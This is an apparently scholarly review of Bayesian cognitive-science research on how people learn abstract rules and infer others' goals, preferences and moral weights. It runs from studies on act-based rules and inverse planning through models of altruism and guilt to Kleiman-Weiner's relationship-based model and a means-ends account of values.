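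Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that people use the "size principle" to decide whether a rule is act-based, forbidding only producing an outcome, or consequence-based, forbidding allowing it as well. If examples of violations are random draws from everything a rule forbids, each example has a probability of 1 divided by the number of forbidden things. Suppose the act-based rule forbids 10 things and the consequence-based rule forbids those and 10 more. Three examples that fit both rules then favour the act-based one by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, because under the wider rule at least one example would probably have shown someone allowing the outcome. In the experiments, adults learned invented rules from sample violations. They tended to infer an act-based rule when the examples showed people producing the outcome, and a consequence-based rule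 when the examples included people allowing it.

Participants concluded that a rule was act-based after just one example of someone producing the outcome. With the sizes above, a single example would favour that conclusion by only 2 to 1, which suggests that people already expected rules to concern acts. Some theorists hold that this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, suggest instead that it is an overhypothesis, which people learn because most of the rules they meet are act-based.

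Ayars and Nichols taught participants either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then introduced a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In a second study, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. A third study used laws that punish people even for accidents, and participants who had seen them were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

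The studies show that a few examples can shift people's expectations about moral rules. They do not show that people originally learned those expectations, because experience could also shift an innate bias. Separating the two accounts would require evidence from children who had grown up with different kinds of rules.

The distinction between acts and outcomes matters for inferring values. A person who will not lie and a person who wants there to be fewer lies may behave alike for years, until one lie would prevent five others. An observer's prediction would then depend on whether they expect moral commitments to concern acts or outcomes. However, participants in these studies learned rules set by someone else, from cases already marked as violations. Someone watching another person's behaviour sees only actions, without labels for the values they honour or break.

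### The dispute over Bayesian models

Critics doubt that we can learn much about the mind from the success of Bayesian models. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected to explanations that rely on rational inference alone and pay little attention to mental processes or to measurements of the environments people learn in. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modellers have so much freedom in setting priors, likelihoods and utilities that they can fit a model to almost any result afterwards. They added that researchers seldom check whether a non-Bayesian model would fit as well. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, accused the field of favouring tasks on which people look rational and of changing assumptions from one task to the next.

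Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* that the critics had misdescribed the models' purpose. In their view, Bayesian inference is a framework for building particular models, and the critics should have compared it with a specific alternative. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, defended the modelling choices that Marcus and Davis had questioned.

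The experiments above give each side some support. Perfors and Tenenbaum tried two versions of their model, one with an extra level of learning, and reported the version with the extra level because it matched people's answers more closely. Both versions showed the same general pattern, but critics worry about this kind of freedom in choosing a model. The explanation of why adults resist conjunctive causes also depends on a strong prior that nobody measured separately. Lucas and colleagues did have a reason to expect that prior, because earlier work had found the same bias in adults.

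An experimenter can limit this freedom by setting the prior. Ambuehl and colleagues describe experiments in which people first learned whether causes were common or rare, and this changed how they judged the same evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. But the method depends on participants accepting what they are shown. Lucas and colleagues began their second experiment by showing participants that only one block in five was a blicket. When later asked about an untested block, participants with no other training still called it a blicket about half the time.

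Felsche and colleagues came closest to meeting the criticism. They measured how much children and monkeys liked each kind of reward, put those preferences into a softmax choice rule, and derived predictions for the main task. They also compared the hierarchical model with one that could learn about individual containers but not about containers in general. The published fit scores imply that the children's choices were about 35 times as probable under the hierarchical model, assuming neither model had extra adjustable parameters. This margin is clear but not huge, given that 80 children made up to six choices each. Random guessing fitted the monkeys' choices better than either model did, so the hierarchical model does not fit just any behaviour.

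Even so, that comparison tested the hierarchical model only against a simpler Bayesian model and chance. Connectionist models, networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections, can also acquire the shape bias, as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer the hierarchical model because it makes clear which overhypothesis is responsible for the bias. That clarity is a good reason for scientists to use the model, but it isn't evidence that toddlers learn this way.

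### From behaviour to mechanism and truth

Advocates of these models often make no claim about the mental processes involved. Kemp and colleagues say that their method of calculation was a convenient way to obtain predictions and was not meant to describe those processes. In *Bayesian Models of Conceptual Development*, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2020) go further and present hierarchical Bayesian learning as a description of how children build models of the world as well as a standard for how they should. But they, too, assume that children have limited resources and must search for good theories among far more candidates than they could evaluate.

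Evidence suggests that people take shortcuts when they search for an explanation. In the research that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people learning a network of causes seem to consider one link at a time, make small changes to their current belief, and give too much weight to recent observations. If they learn that X causes Y and Y causes Z, they often add a direct link from X to Z that does not exist. In a 2025 experiment, Musolff and Zimmermann gave participants two possible models of what determined an outcome. When participants had to work out each model's predictions themselves, they used only the more likely model, although they still acknowledged that the other might be right. Under Bayes' rule, they would have weighed both. Someone who did the same with motives might admit that a friend could be either shy or unfriendly, but still act as if the more likely explanation were certain.

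The accuracy of people's beliefs depends heavily on the circumstances. Ambuehl and colleagues cite one study in which people who could intervene freely on a system of three variables picked the correct causal structure from two options 87% of the time. In another, people who only watched such a system for 50 trials did no better than chance at picking from five. The tasks differ in more than one way, but the review finds across many studies that people learn structure better when they can intervene, when the system has little noise, and when each effect has few causes. Someone trying to work out another person's values usually has none of these advantages.

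Experiments on overhypotheses rarely test whether the overhypothesis holds outside the laboratory, because the experimenter decides what is in the boxes. Smith and colleagues' vocabulary results are an exception. The toddlers learned more words at home because many of the nouns that young children learn name things of similar shape. The researchers expected that they could teach other overhypotheses the same way, but that these would help outside the laboratory only if they matched real nouns. An overhypothesis about values would likewise help only with people whose values fit it.

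More experience does not always correct a false overhypothesis. People who never attend to something that matters may become steadily more confident in the factors they do track. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study that observed this among seaweed farmers, who had years of practice and strong reasons to get it right. For example, a person who never considers that a colleague might be supporting a sick parent could watch him refuse every invitation for years and grow more certain that he is mean.

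## How people infer one another's preferences from choices

To infer what someone wants from what they do, an observer needs some idea of how wants lead to actions. In the account that cognitive scientists call inverse planning, the observer assumes that people act sensibly to get what they want. The observer works out what a person would probably do under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the person's actions to the goal. If a man walks past two cafés to reach a third, he probably wants something that only the third offers, because otherwise he would have stopped sooner.

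People seem to make this assumption from infancy. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which infants aged six to 12 months expected even simple shapes on a screen to take efficient routes to their goals. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children assume that people plan their actions to maximize utility.

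### Reading goals from movement

Baker and colleagues tested whether adults' judgments match the Bayesian calculation. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters said each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely it was that the alien was heading for each goal.

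In the model, each move carries a penalty until the alien reaches its goal, so short routes are best. The alien chooses its moves by the softmax rule, which allows for some detours. If it walks round the wall when it could have taken a shorter route to B through the gap, the model lowers the probability that it wants B. If the wall has no gap, the same walk leaves A and B about equally likely. Participants judged both cases as the model did.

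The observer also needs a prior on goals, and Baker and colleagues compared several. When the model assumed that each alien had one fixed goal, its predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.82. Allowing for a stop on the way raised the correlation to 0.93, and allowing the alien to change goals raised it to 0.97. A simple rule based only on the latest move did almost as well, at 0.96, because that move usually pointed to the right goal. The rule failed when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. In those cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had ignored the gap, while the rule predicted about equal ratings.

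In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Their ratings correlated at 0.95 with the model that allowed changes of mind and 0.91 with the simple rule, but only 0.57 with the model that had one fixed goal.

The prior on goals also affected how erratic the aliens appeared. The fixed-goal model could explain a sudden turn only as a mistake, so it fitted the first experiment best with a β of 0.5, which describes a careless planner. The model that allowed goals to change fitted best with a β of 2, which describes a more careful one. An observer who assumes that people never change their goals will therefore conclude that people are bad at achieving them.

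Baker and colleagues also sketched a fuller model but left it for later work. In that model, a person's goals in each situation come from general preferences that hold across situations. This resembles the structure that a hierarchical model of values would need.

### What the alternatives reveal

How strongly a choice indicates a preference depends on what else the person could have chosen. Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman showed in 2010 that young children take this into account. Preschoolers and 20-month-olds watched someone take five toys of one kind from a box that held two kinds. They inferred that the person preferred that kind if it was scarce in the box, but not if it made up most of the toys.

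If someone takes five toys of the same kind from a box where that kind is rare, it is statistically sound to infer that they like that kind. When one toy in five is of that kind, a person picking at random from a large box will draw five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. When four in five are, it will happen about once in three tries, so there is little need to suppose that the person likes them.

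*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) explained such findings with a model like those economists use to infer what consumers want from what they buy. The same model accounted for how children learn whether another person shares their tastes and use this to judge whether a hidden object is desirable. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) notes that the earlier work covered only 11 different choices, and tests an essentially identical model on adults with many more.

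In this model, the utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of the things in it, and the softmax rule links utilities to choices. Jern and colleagues give an example in which a candy is worth either 1 or 2 points to the chooser, with a prior probability of 0.40 that it is worth 2. The table shows how the probability that candy X is worth 2 points changes after different choices.

| What the person chose | Probability that X is worth 2 |
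|---|---|
| A bag with A and X over a bag with B and X | 0.40 |
| A bag with A and X over a bag with B | 0.45 |
| X over A | 0.51 |
| X over A and B | 0.56 |

If candy X is in every bag, the choice gives no evidence about whether the person likes X. If the chosen bag also contains candy A, the person may have wanted A or just more candy. Of the four cases, choosing X alone over several alternatives is the strongest evidence of a preference for X.

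In the main experiment, 85 students ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. For half of them the items were candies, and for the other half they were electric shocks to different parts of the body, so "liking" X meant tolerating it. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, although Jern and colleagues had not adjusted any of its parameters to fit the students' rankings.

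Other versions of the model used only part of Bayes' rule. One used how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favourite, and ignored how probable it was for everyone else. For candies, its ranking correlated with people's at −0.51. Another was based only on how surprising the choice was overall, and its correlation was 0.74. People seem to combine both.

People may instead use rules of thumb, such as "the more someone gives up, the more they must like what they chose". Jern and colleagues listed ten features that such rules could use and fitted a weight to each. For candies, even all ten features together did not outperform the inverse model. For shocks, two features were enough to do so, and a single feature described 21 of 39 participants better than the inverse model did. The best feature varied from person to person. The evidence for inverse reasoning is therefore weaker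 when people judge choices among unpleasant things.

Rules of thumb can also conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and one other candy, passing up two bags with two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, passing up two bags with one candy each. Lee gave up more candies, but only X can explain Rachel's choice. A theory from the 1970s had a rule for each of these considerations but no way to weigh them against each other. The inverse model predicts that Rachel has a slightly stronger preference for X, because the other candy may have attracted Lee. In a second experiment, twenty people judged this pair, and on average they agreed with the model. In a third experiment, people did not expect others to choose the best option every time.

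The model gave every candy the same prior and treated the candies as independent. *Social cognition*, an online chapter that teaches a version of the model, points out that an observer who learns that someone likes pineapples therefore learns nothing about whether they like grapefruit. Assuming independence suits a study of coloured candies, because participants had no reason to expect any pattern in which ones a person likes. An observer of values would need to drop the assumption, because values are useful for prediction only if they connect one choice with another.

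### Inferring how much someone cares about others

Many choices affect other people, so an observer may want to know how much the chooser cares about them. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2026) goes further by measuring several social motives at once, along with people's beliefs about those motives.

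Their experiments use a simple game. One player, the chooser, picks between two options, each of which gives some points to the chooser and some to a passive partner. A basic version of the chooser's utility function is

U = s × own + a × other − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0)

where "own" and "other" are the two players' points. The weight s is self-interest and a is altruism. The weight e, which the researchers call envy, is dislike of being behind, and g, which they call guilt, is dislike of being ahead. (Guilt here does not imply that the chooser did anything wrong.) The "max" means that each of the last two terms counts only when there is a gap in that direction. Fuller versions raise the payoffs and gaps to a power, so that a large gap can matter more or less than in proportion to its size. Economists call these weights social preferences, but they resemble values,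 because each guides choices across many different games.

The same choice can come from different motives. Suppose a chooser with s = 1 can take 5 points and leave her partner 1, or take 4 points each. If her altruism weight a is 0.5 and g and e are zero, the equal split is better for her by 0.5. It is better by the same amount if her guilt weight g is 0.375 and a and e are zero. An observer who sees her choose the equal split therefore learns nothing about whether altruism or guilt was the reason.

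A different game can distinguish altruism from guilt. In this game, she chooses between 3 points each and 3 for herself with 5 for her partner. If she is altruistic, giving her partner 5 raises her utility by 1 point, so under the softmax rule she does it with probability 0.73. If she is motivated by guilt, she is indifferent because she is not ahead in either case, so the probability is 0.50. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, seeing her give her partner 5 raises the probability of altruism to 0.59.

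In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that an observer who watches artificial agents in only one group cannot fully determine the agents' own rewards, even when the observer knows how altruistic they are. Watching each agent in suitably different groups can remove nearly all of this ambiguity.

Stanley and colleagues model an observer's beliefs about a chooser as a probability distribution over the weights. Before the first choice, this distribution is a population prior with a bell curve for each weight. Each curve's mean is the weight the observer expects of people in general, and its spread is how unsure the observer is about any one person. After each choice, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every combination of weights, and the result is the prior for the next round with the same chooser.

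To check that this procedure could recover a chooser's motives, the researchers simulated 945 pairs of artificial players, matching each of 15 choosers with each of 63 predictors. The choosers differed in altruism and consistency. The predictors differed in how altruistic they expected choosers to be, how sure they were of this, and how erratic they assumed choosers were. Each pair played 24 rounds with random payoffs.

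By the last round, the predictors' beliefs about altruism correlated with the truth at 0.89. The correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic. Predictors that started with less certain beliefs reached the truth faster. The simulation made the predictors' task easier because the choosers followed the choice rule and the form of utility function that the predictors assumed, and every chooser had the same level of self-interest.

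### Predicting four programmed agents

Stanley and colleagues then asked 83 people to predict the choices of four programmed agents. One agent valued its own and its partner's points equally. Another cared only about its own points. A competitive agent wanted more for itself and less for its partner, and a masochistic one wanted less for itself. In each trial, participants watched an agent make a choice and then predicted what the same agent would do in another game. They made 160 predictions each, without learning whether they were right.

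One observation was rarely enough to identify an agent, so participants had to combine evidence from several games. For example, every agent except the masochistic one would take an option that gave the chooser 4 more points and the partner 2 fewer.

The researchers scored each model by its total loss, which rises when the model gives a low probability to a prediction that a participant made. Their Bayesian model had a loss of 5,811. A version that never updated its initial beliefs scored 10,684, one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058, and random guessing scored 13,272. People therefore seem to remember what they believed about each agent and revise it as they see more. As Stanley and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that people use Bayes' rule, since other methods also combine memory with new evidence.

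The researchers next asked whether people sort others into a few types, such as generous, selfish and competitive. They defined 25 possible types by combining five levels of self-interest with five levels of altruism. They tested every set of three or four types, 14,950 models in all, and a sample of sets of five and six. For each set, they found the prior over types that best fitted participants' predictions. The best of these more than 15,000 models had a loss of about 8,500. Fitting its prior separately to each participant, as they had done for their own model, reduced the loss only to about 8,470.

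Stanley and colleagues conclude that people represent others' motives as positions on a continuous scale. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that people consider more than a handful of possibilities, because the researchers' own model gave similar results on a coarse five-by-five grid, which amounts to 25 types. The comparison also left out envy and guilt.

Another model started with only the four types of agent in the experiment, in the right proportions, and did worse than random guessing, with a loss of 17,381. An accurate prior can therefore be a poor description of what people believe. In this case, participants probably kept considering possibilities that the model ruled out, because they did not know there were only four types.

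### What people expected and what choosers did

In the second experiment, 73 students played with one another in groups of four to eight. They alternated between choosing and predicting, so the researchers could estimate what each student wanted and what that student expected others to want. Each payoff was a random number from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible games.

The researchers compared 526 utility functions, with a penalty for extra parameters. The best one had the four weights described above and three separate exponents: one for the chooser's points, one for the partner's points, and one for the gap between them. When the researchers allowed two functions instead of one, the second function described 37 of the 73 participants better than the first. It measures payoffs as gains or losses from the midpoint of 3.

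The table shows the average weights, estimated with the best single function.

| Weight | Choosers' own weights | What predictors initially expected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy (dislike of being behind) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt (dislike of being ahead) | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors correctly expected people to care most about their own points, but underestimated how much. They also expected people to dislike being behind (envy) more than being ahead (guilt), but choosers showed the reverse. Guilt outweighed envy in 68% of choosers, while only 42% of predictors initially expected guilt to be stronger. The predictors' expectation that envy would be stronger matches an influential economic model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999.

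Average guilt and average envy differed by about 0.24 in each group, but in opposite directions. Based on the published averages and spreads, that difference is more than three standard errors from zero for choosers and about two and a half for predictors. The mistaken expectation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but 73 students are a narrow basis for a claim about people in general.

The motives behind the choices are also less certain than the table suggests. Players knew they might meet again, so someone who was ahead may have been generous in the hope of getting something back. Strong self-interest can also hide envy, because a chooser who is behind often has a selfish reason to pick the same option an envious person would. When the researchers simulated choosers with known weights, the estimates for individuals correlated with the true weights at 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for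 guilt, compared with 0.86 for altruism. Another simulation suggested that the group average for guilt was reliable.

Stanley and colleagues report that people valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure is the average of 30 people's individual ratios, after excluding anyone who put a negative weight on either payoff. A few people with almost no altruism can raise such an average considerably. On average, the same 30 people gave their own payoff about three quarters of the combined weight, or about three to one. A third of all choosers put a negative weight on their partner's payoff, meaning they were willing to give something up to leave the partner worse off.

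Participants did not seem to assume that others were like themselves. The correlation between a person's own altruism and the altruism they expected from others was 0.03, and none of the correlations for the other weights was statistically significant. Errors in the individual estimates could hide a modest link, but not a strong one.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn sensibly about a particular person while starting from a mistaken view of people in general. A system could copy how people update their beliefs without copying their starting point. Stanley and colleagues propose basing the priors of later models on measured social preferences, which here would mean using the choosers' column of the table instead of the predictors'.

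### Whether people learn the prior from others

These studies mainly test inference about one person at a time. None of the experiments on adults tests whether people learn a population prior from the people they have already observed. Baker and colleagues specified the possible kinds of goal themselves and fitted one or two parameters to the ratings. Jern and colleagues chose the same prior for every candy in advance, and found that changing its mean and spread made little difference to the ranking. The children in the study by Kushnir and colleagues used statistics about the toys in a box, not about other people's tastes.

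Stanley and colleagues come closest, because their model has an explicit population prior. But they estimated each participant's prior from that participant's predictions, and the model starts from the same prior with every new partner. After a participant met three spiteful partners, the model would start with the same predictions for the fourth as for the first. A hierarchical learner would expect the fourth to be more spiteful than it had expected the first to be, just as someone who has opened several one-colour bags expects the next bag to hold one colour.

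An experiment could test whether people learn the prior by showing some participants a series of generous choosers and others a series of spiteful ones. Both groups would then see a new chooser make the same ambiguous choice, such as the equal split that could come from either altruism or guilt, and predict what that person would do next. If people learn the prior, the two groups should make different predictions. The experimenter could also vary how much the earlier choosers differed. People who had seen very similar choosers should be more confident about the new one, and slower to change their minds if that person turned out to be different.

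## What the abstract level of a model of values can contain

A population prior must describe people in some set of terms, and those terms limit what a learner can discover. Stanley and colleagues described each person by four weights, one of which was altruism towards a partner in a game. Those weights were enough to predict how students treat one another in a laboratory. But most people would give up more for a sister than for a stranger, and a single altruism weight cannot represent that difference.

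Researchers have proposed richer structures for the abstract level. Some of these structures organise values by a person's relationships to others, and some by which things are means to which ends. They make different predictions about unobserved cases, and each leaves something for a system to learn in another way.

### Concern for others as a sum over relationships

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a model of how a child could learn whose interests count, and by how much, from watching a few people make a few choices. In the model, each person puts a weight on each of six principles: the person's own welfare, kin, members of the same group, everyone, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity. Direct reciprocity covers particular people the person exchanges help with, such as friends and neighbours. Indirect reciprocity covers a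 wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends. The weights are positive and add up to one.

A person's concern for somebody else is the sum of the weights on all the relationships between them. The person's utility is then

U = w × (own welfare) + (1 − w) × [sum over other people of concern × their welfare]

where w is the weight on the person's own welfare.

Suppose a woman has weights of 0.4 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on everyone, with nothing on reciprocity. She can give up 2 units of welfare so that a cousin who belongs to her group gains 10. Her concern for the cousin is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.6, so helping scores

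0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.8

Doing nothing scores 0, so she helps. Only the weight on everyone applies to a stranger outside the group, which makes her concern 0.1 and the score

0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.2

so she does not help. She would help the stranger only if the stranger gained at least 6.7 times what she lost, whereas for the cousin 1.1 times would be enough.

These answers assume she always picks the better option. The model uses the softmax rule instead. With the β of 5 that the researchers chose for their simulations, she would help the stranger with probability 0.27 and would almost certainly help the cousin.

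The relationships greatly reduce what a learner has to find out. In a society of 20 people, there are 380 facts about how much one person cares about another. With six weights for each person, the learner needs only 120 numbers, which also cover people who have not yet appeared. Someone who knows the woman's weight on kin can predict how she will treat a nephew who is born next year.

A further level covers people about whom the learner knows nothing except their group:

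weights of a person ~ Normal(average weights in the person's group, spread within the group)

after which the model adjusts the weights so that they are positive and add up to one. The average is the group norm. The learner does not know it in advance, and infers it together with the weights of each member. Some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption and others as a duty, so a learner who has watched several members of a group can make a reasonable guess about whether the next one will hire his brother.

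### Recovering the weights from choices

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, each with one relative. In some choices, an agent could accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit. In others, it chose which of two other agents would receive a benefit. The stakes varied from choice to choice. The learner knew who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, but had to infer the reciprocal relationships along with the weights. Most of the choices it saw were made by its own relatives and group.

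The researchers examined the learner's estimates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices. The learner soon had good estimates for its relatives and its own group but remained very uncertain about the other group. It quickly identified who belonged to the cooperative community, because each agent either belonged or did not. It identified pairs with a direct reciprocal relationship more slowly and with more mistakes, because such pairs were rare and evidence about one pair was little help in identifying another.

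The learner needs to see how people treat different kinds of recipient, as an invented example shows. Suppose a man has a weight of 0.4 on himself and 0.1 on everyone. He is either kin-minded, with 0.4 on kin and 0.1 on his group, or group-minded, with those two weights reversed. His concern for a cousin in his group is 0.6 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which he is from how often he helps that cousin. The learner can get evidence from how he treats an unrelated colleague in his group. With the same stakes as before and a β of 1, he would help the colleague with probability 0.60 if he is kin-minded and 0.90 if he is group-minded. If the two were equally likely beforehand, seeing him help raises the probability that he is group-minded only to 0.60, while seeing him refuse raises the probability that he is kin-minded to 0.80.

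All the results in the paper come from simulated agents that followed the model's own choice rule and six principles. The results therefore show that a learner with the right structure can recover the weights, but not that people's concern for others has this structure. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say they are committed to a hierarchy of some kind but not to the particular distributions.

Two simplifications matter for inferring values. First, the researchers fixed the spread within each group, so the learner could not discover that one group is nearly unanimous and another deeply divided. In the marble model, the learner did discover how closely each bag kept to the average of the stack. Second, the researchers treated the weights as uncorrelated except that they had to add up to one, although people who put a high weight on kin may also tend to put a high weight on their group. *A Computational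 Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applied a related model to the Moral Machine, an online survey of dilemmas about self-driving cars, and that model does allow such correlations.

### Whether people have such weights

Experiments on people support parts of this picture. In *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues, 2023), people made a series of hypothetical choices between money for themselves and a different sum for a particular person they knew. The point where they switched from giving to keeping determines their "welfare tradeoff ratio" towards that person. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 towards a friend would give up to $5 for the friend to have $10. The woman in the example above would have a ratio of 0.9 towards her cousin and 0.15 towards the stranger.

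People's choices were consistent enough to suggest a fairly stable weight. For the average student in California, a single switching point accounted for about 97% of choices, and for students in Buenos Aires, about 94%. It would have accounted for 71% of random answers. Among the Shuar, who farm and forage in the Ecuadorian Amazon, it accounted for 85 to 88% of choices, compared with 68% for random answers.

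The importance of relationships varied between the groups. The average ratio was 0.62 towards a close friend and 0.34 towards an acquaintance among the Californian students, and 0.75 and 0.50 among the Argentine students. Among the Shuar, it was about 0.45 towards friends, acquaintances and siblings alike. Delton and colleagues suggest that the Shuar may invest in weaker ties because allies offer protection where killings have been common, but they did not test this explanation. A system that had learned its norms from the students would wrongly expect a Shuar man to favour his brother over an acquaintance.

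The ratios also varied more among the Shuar, with a standard deviation of about 0.67, than among the Californian students, with about 0.36. Some of that gap could be measurement error, since each student answered six series of questions about each person, while each Shuar participant answered only one. But the gap is still a reason to let a model learn how much the members of each group vary, instead of fixing the spread as the simulations did.

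People can also infer such a weight from very little evidence. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, showed participants two choices by each of ten imaginary acquaintances, then asked how likely each was to give them money in five other cases. The five generous acquaintances all gave up the same total and delivered almost the same total, but their choices implied different weights. One gave up $29 so that the participant could have $29, which suggests a high weight. Another gave up only $5 for the participant to have $35, and $9 for them to have $90.

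Participants expected more from the acquaintances whose choices implied a higher weight, and their average predictions correlated with a Bayesian model's at 0.98 in one study and 0.99 in another. Much of that correlation comes from the easy contrast between generous and selfish acquaintances, but the inferred weights still helped to predict participants' answers after the researchers controlled for that contrast.

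Quillien and colleagues first planned to give the model a prior that reflected how people actually play such games, but a prior that reflected what participants expected of acquaintances fitted better. The average ratio in that prior was 0.55, well above the 0.34 that Delton and colleagues had measured among students at the same university. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is in the same direction as the one Stanley and colleagues found, where people expected more altruism than choosers showed.

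These studies support the lower levels of the Kleiman-Weiner model, in which people weigh one another's welfare and can estimate the weights others use. They do not test whether people represent group norms. Quillien and colleagues estimated a single weight for each acquaintance, and everyone faced the same ten.

### How learners set their own values

A learner can infer other people's weights without knowing which weights to adopt. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two processes for adopting them. In one, external alignment, learners move their weights towards those of the people they care about. The formula penalises the squared distance between the learner's weights and each other person's, in proportion to the learner's concern for that person. The best weights are therefore an average of other people's, with each person counted in proportion to that concern. If a child's concern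 is 1.0 for her mother and 0.1 for each of ten other people, and her mother's weight on kin is 0.5 while each of the others' is 0.3, the child will settle on 0.4.

External alignment gives a reason to expect group norms, because children who average over the same adults will end up with similar weights. An average always lies within the range of the weights that go into it, so a society where nobody cares about outsiders cannot come to care about them through external alignment alone. A moral exemplar such as Martin Luther King can change people's weights, but only because the exemplar already holds the new values.

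Internal alignment can produce values that nobody in the society held before. In the model, a person can have an attachment to somebody that their relationship does not explain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the low value he has learned to place on black people. The learner then adjusts the weights on his principles so that they better explain how much he cares about each person.

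For example, suppose kin and reciprocity play no role, and a learner has 9 fellow group members and 10 outsiders. He puts a weight of 0.3 on the group and 0.1 on everyone, so his concern is 0.4 for each group member and 0.1 for each outsider. He then forms an attachment of strength 1 to one outsider, which raises his concern for that person to 1.1 and his average concern for outsiders to 0.2. The best-fitting weights are now 0.2 on everyone and 0.2 on the group, so the friendship has doubled the weight he puts on the other outsiders, whom he has never met.

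If the learner repeats the step from his new weights, the weight on everyone rises to 0.3 and then to 0.4, at which point the group no longer counts. In this simplified case, one friendship makes him completely impartial, because the attachment stays just as strong after he has adjusted his principles to account for it. External alignment would pull him back towards his neighbours' values, but the example still suggests that the model may exaggerate how far attachments can change people. People may instead treat a friend as an exception, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people often live with such inconsistencies.

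The researchers ran both processes over many generations, starting from a society that cared mainly about kin and group. When a quarter of the agents in each generation formed an attachment to somebody chosen at random, impartial principles became dominant after three generations. With 15% the same shift took many generations, and with 5% values changed very little. When agents formed attachments mostly to those they met most often, who tended to belong to their own group, the shift took about ten generations even with 25%. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed.

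This might help to explain why, in some countries, attitudes towards gay people have changed faster than attitudes towards other races. A father with a closed social circle may still discover that his son is gay, but segregation can prevent him from ever befriending someone of another race. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody fitted the simulations to opinion data.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a "moral ratchet". In their simulation, a society that starts out impartial does not become narrower when its members grow attached to people in their own group, because impartial principles already cover those people. But this simulation included only positive attachments. In a separate simulation of individual learners, hatred of one person narrowed an impartial learner's values.

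A system that infers values can end up relying on a group norm that has gone out of date. The model implies that the system could look for early signs of change among people who have formed close ties outside their group.

### Values linked as means and ends

A model of relationships covers whose welfare matters to a person but not what that welfare consists of. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) introduces the "value generalization problem", the problem of predicting values that a person's behaviour never reveals. For example, we can be confident that the French president's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although nobody has watched him react to one there. The problem also includes predicting values about outcomes that have never happened to anyone, such as the effects of a new technology.

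Statistical methods work well where there are many precedents. Spotify can predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band because millions of others have heard it. De Font-Reaulx thinks such methods will be unreliable for very personal circumstances and cannot work for events without precedent. An alternative uses the fact that people value many things for the sake of other things. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it.

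The proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + [sum over the effects x of Impact(o, x)]

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of the outcome, or what it is worth to the person apart from its consequences. The impact on each effect x is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

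The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, not the true chances. They must also concern what o would cause. Carrying an umbrella goes with rain, but nobody should infer that a farmer who wants rain will value umbrellas. A little algebra reduces the formula to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

which is how much the person cares about the effect, multiplied by how much difference they think o makes to it.

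De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. To add some numbers, suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine reduces her chance of flu from 20% to 8%. The vaccine's impact is then 100 × 0.12, or 12. If the injection is worth −3 to her because it hurts, vaccination has a value of 9 and she will choose it. If she is already immune, the impact is zero and vaccination has a value of −3.

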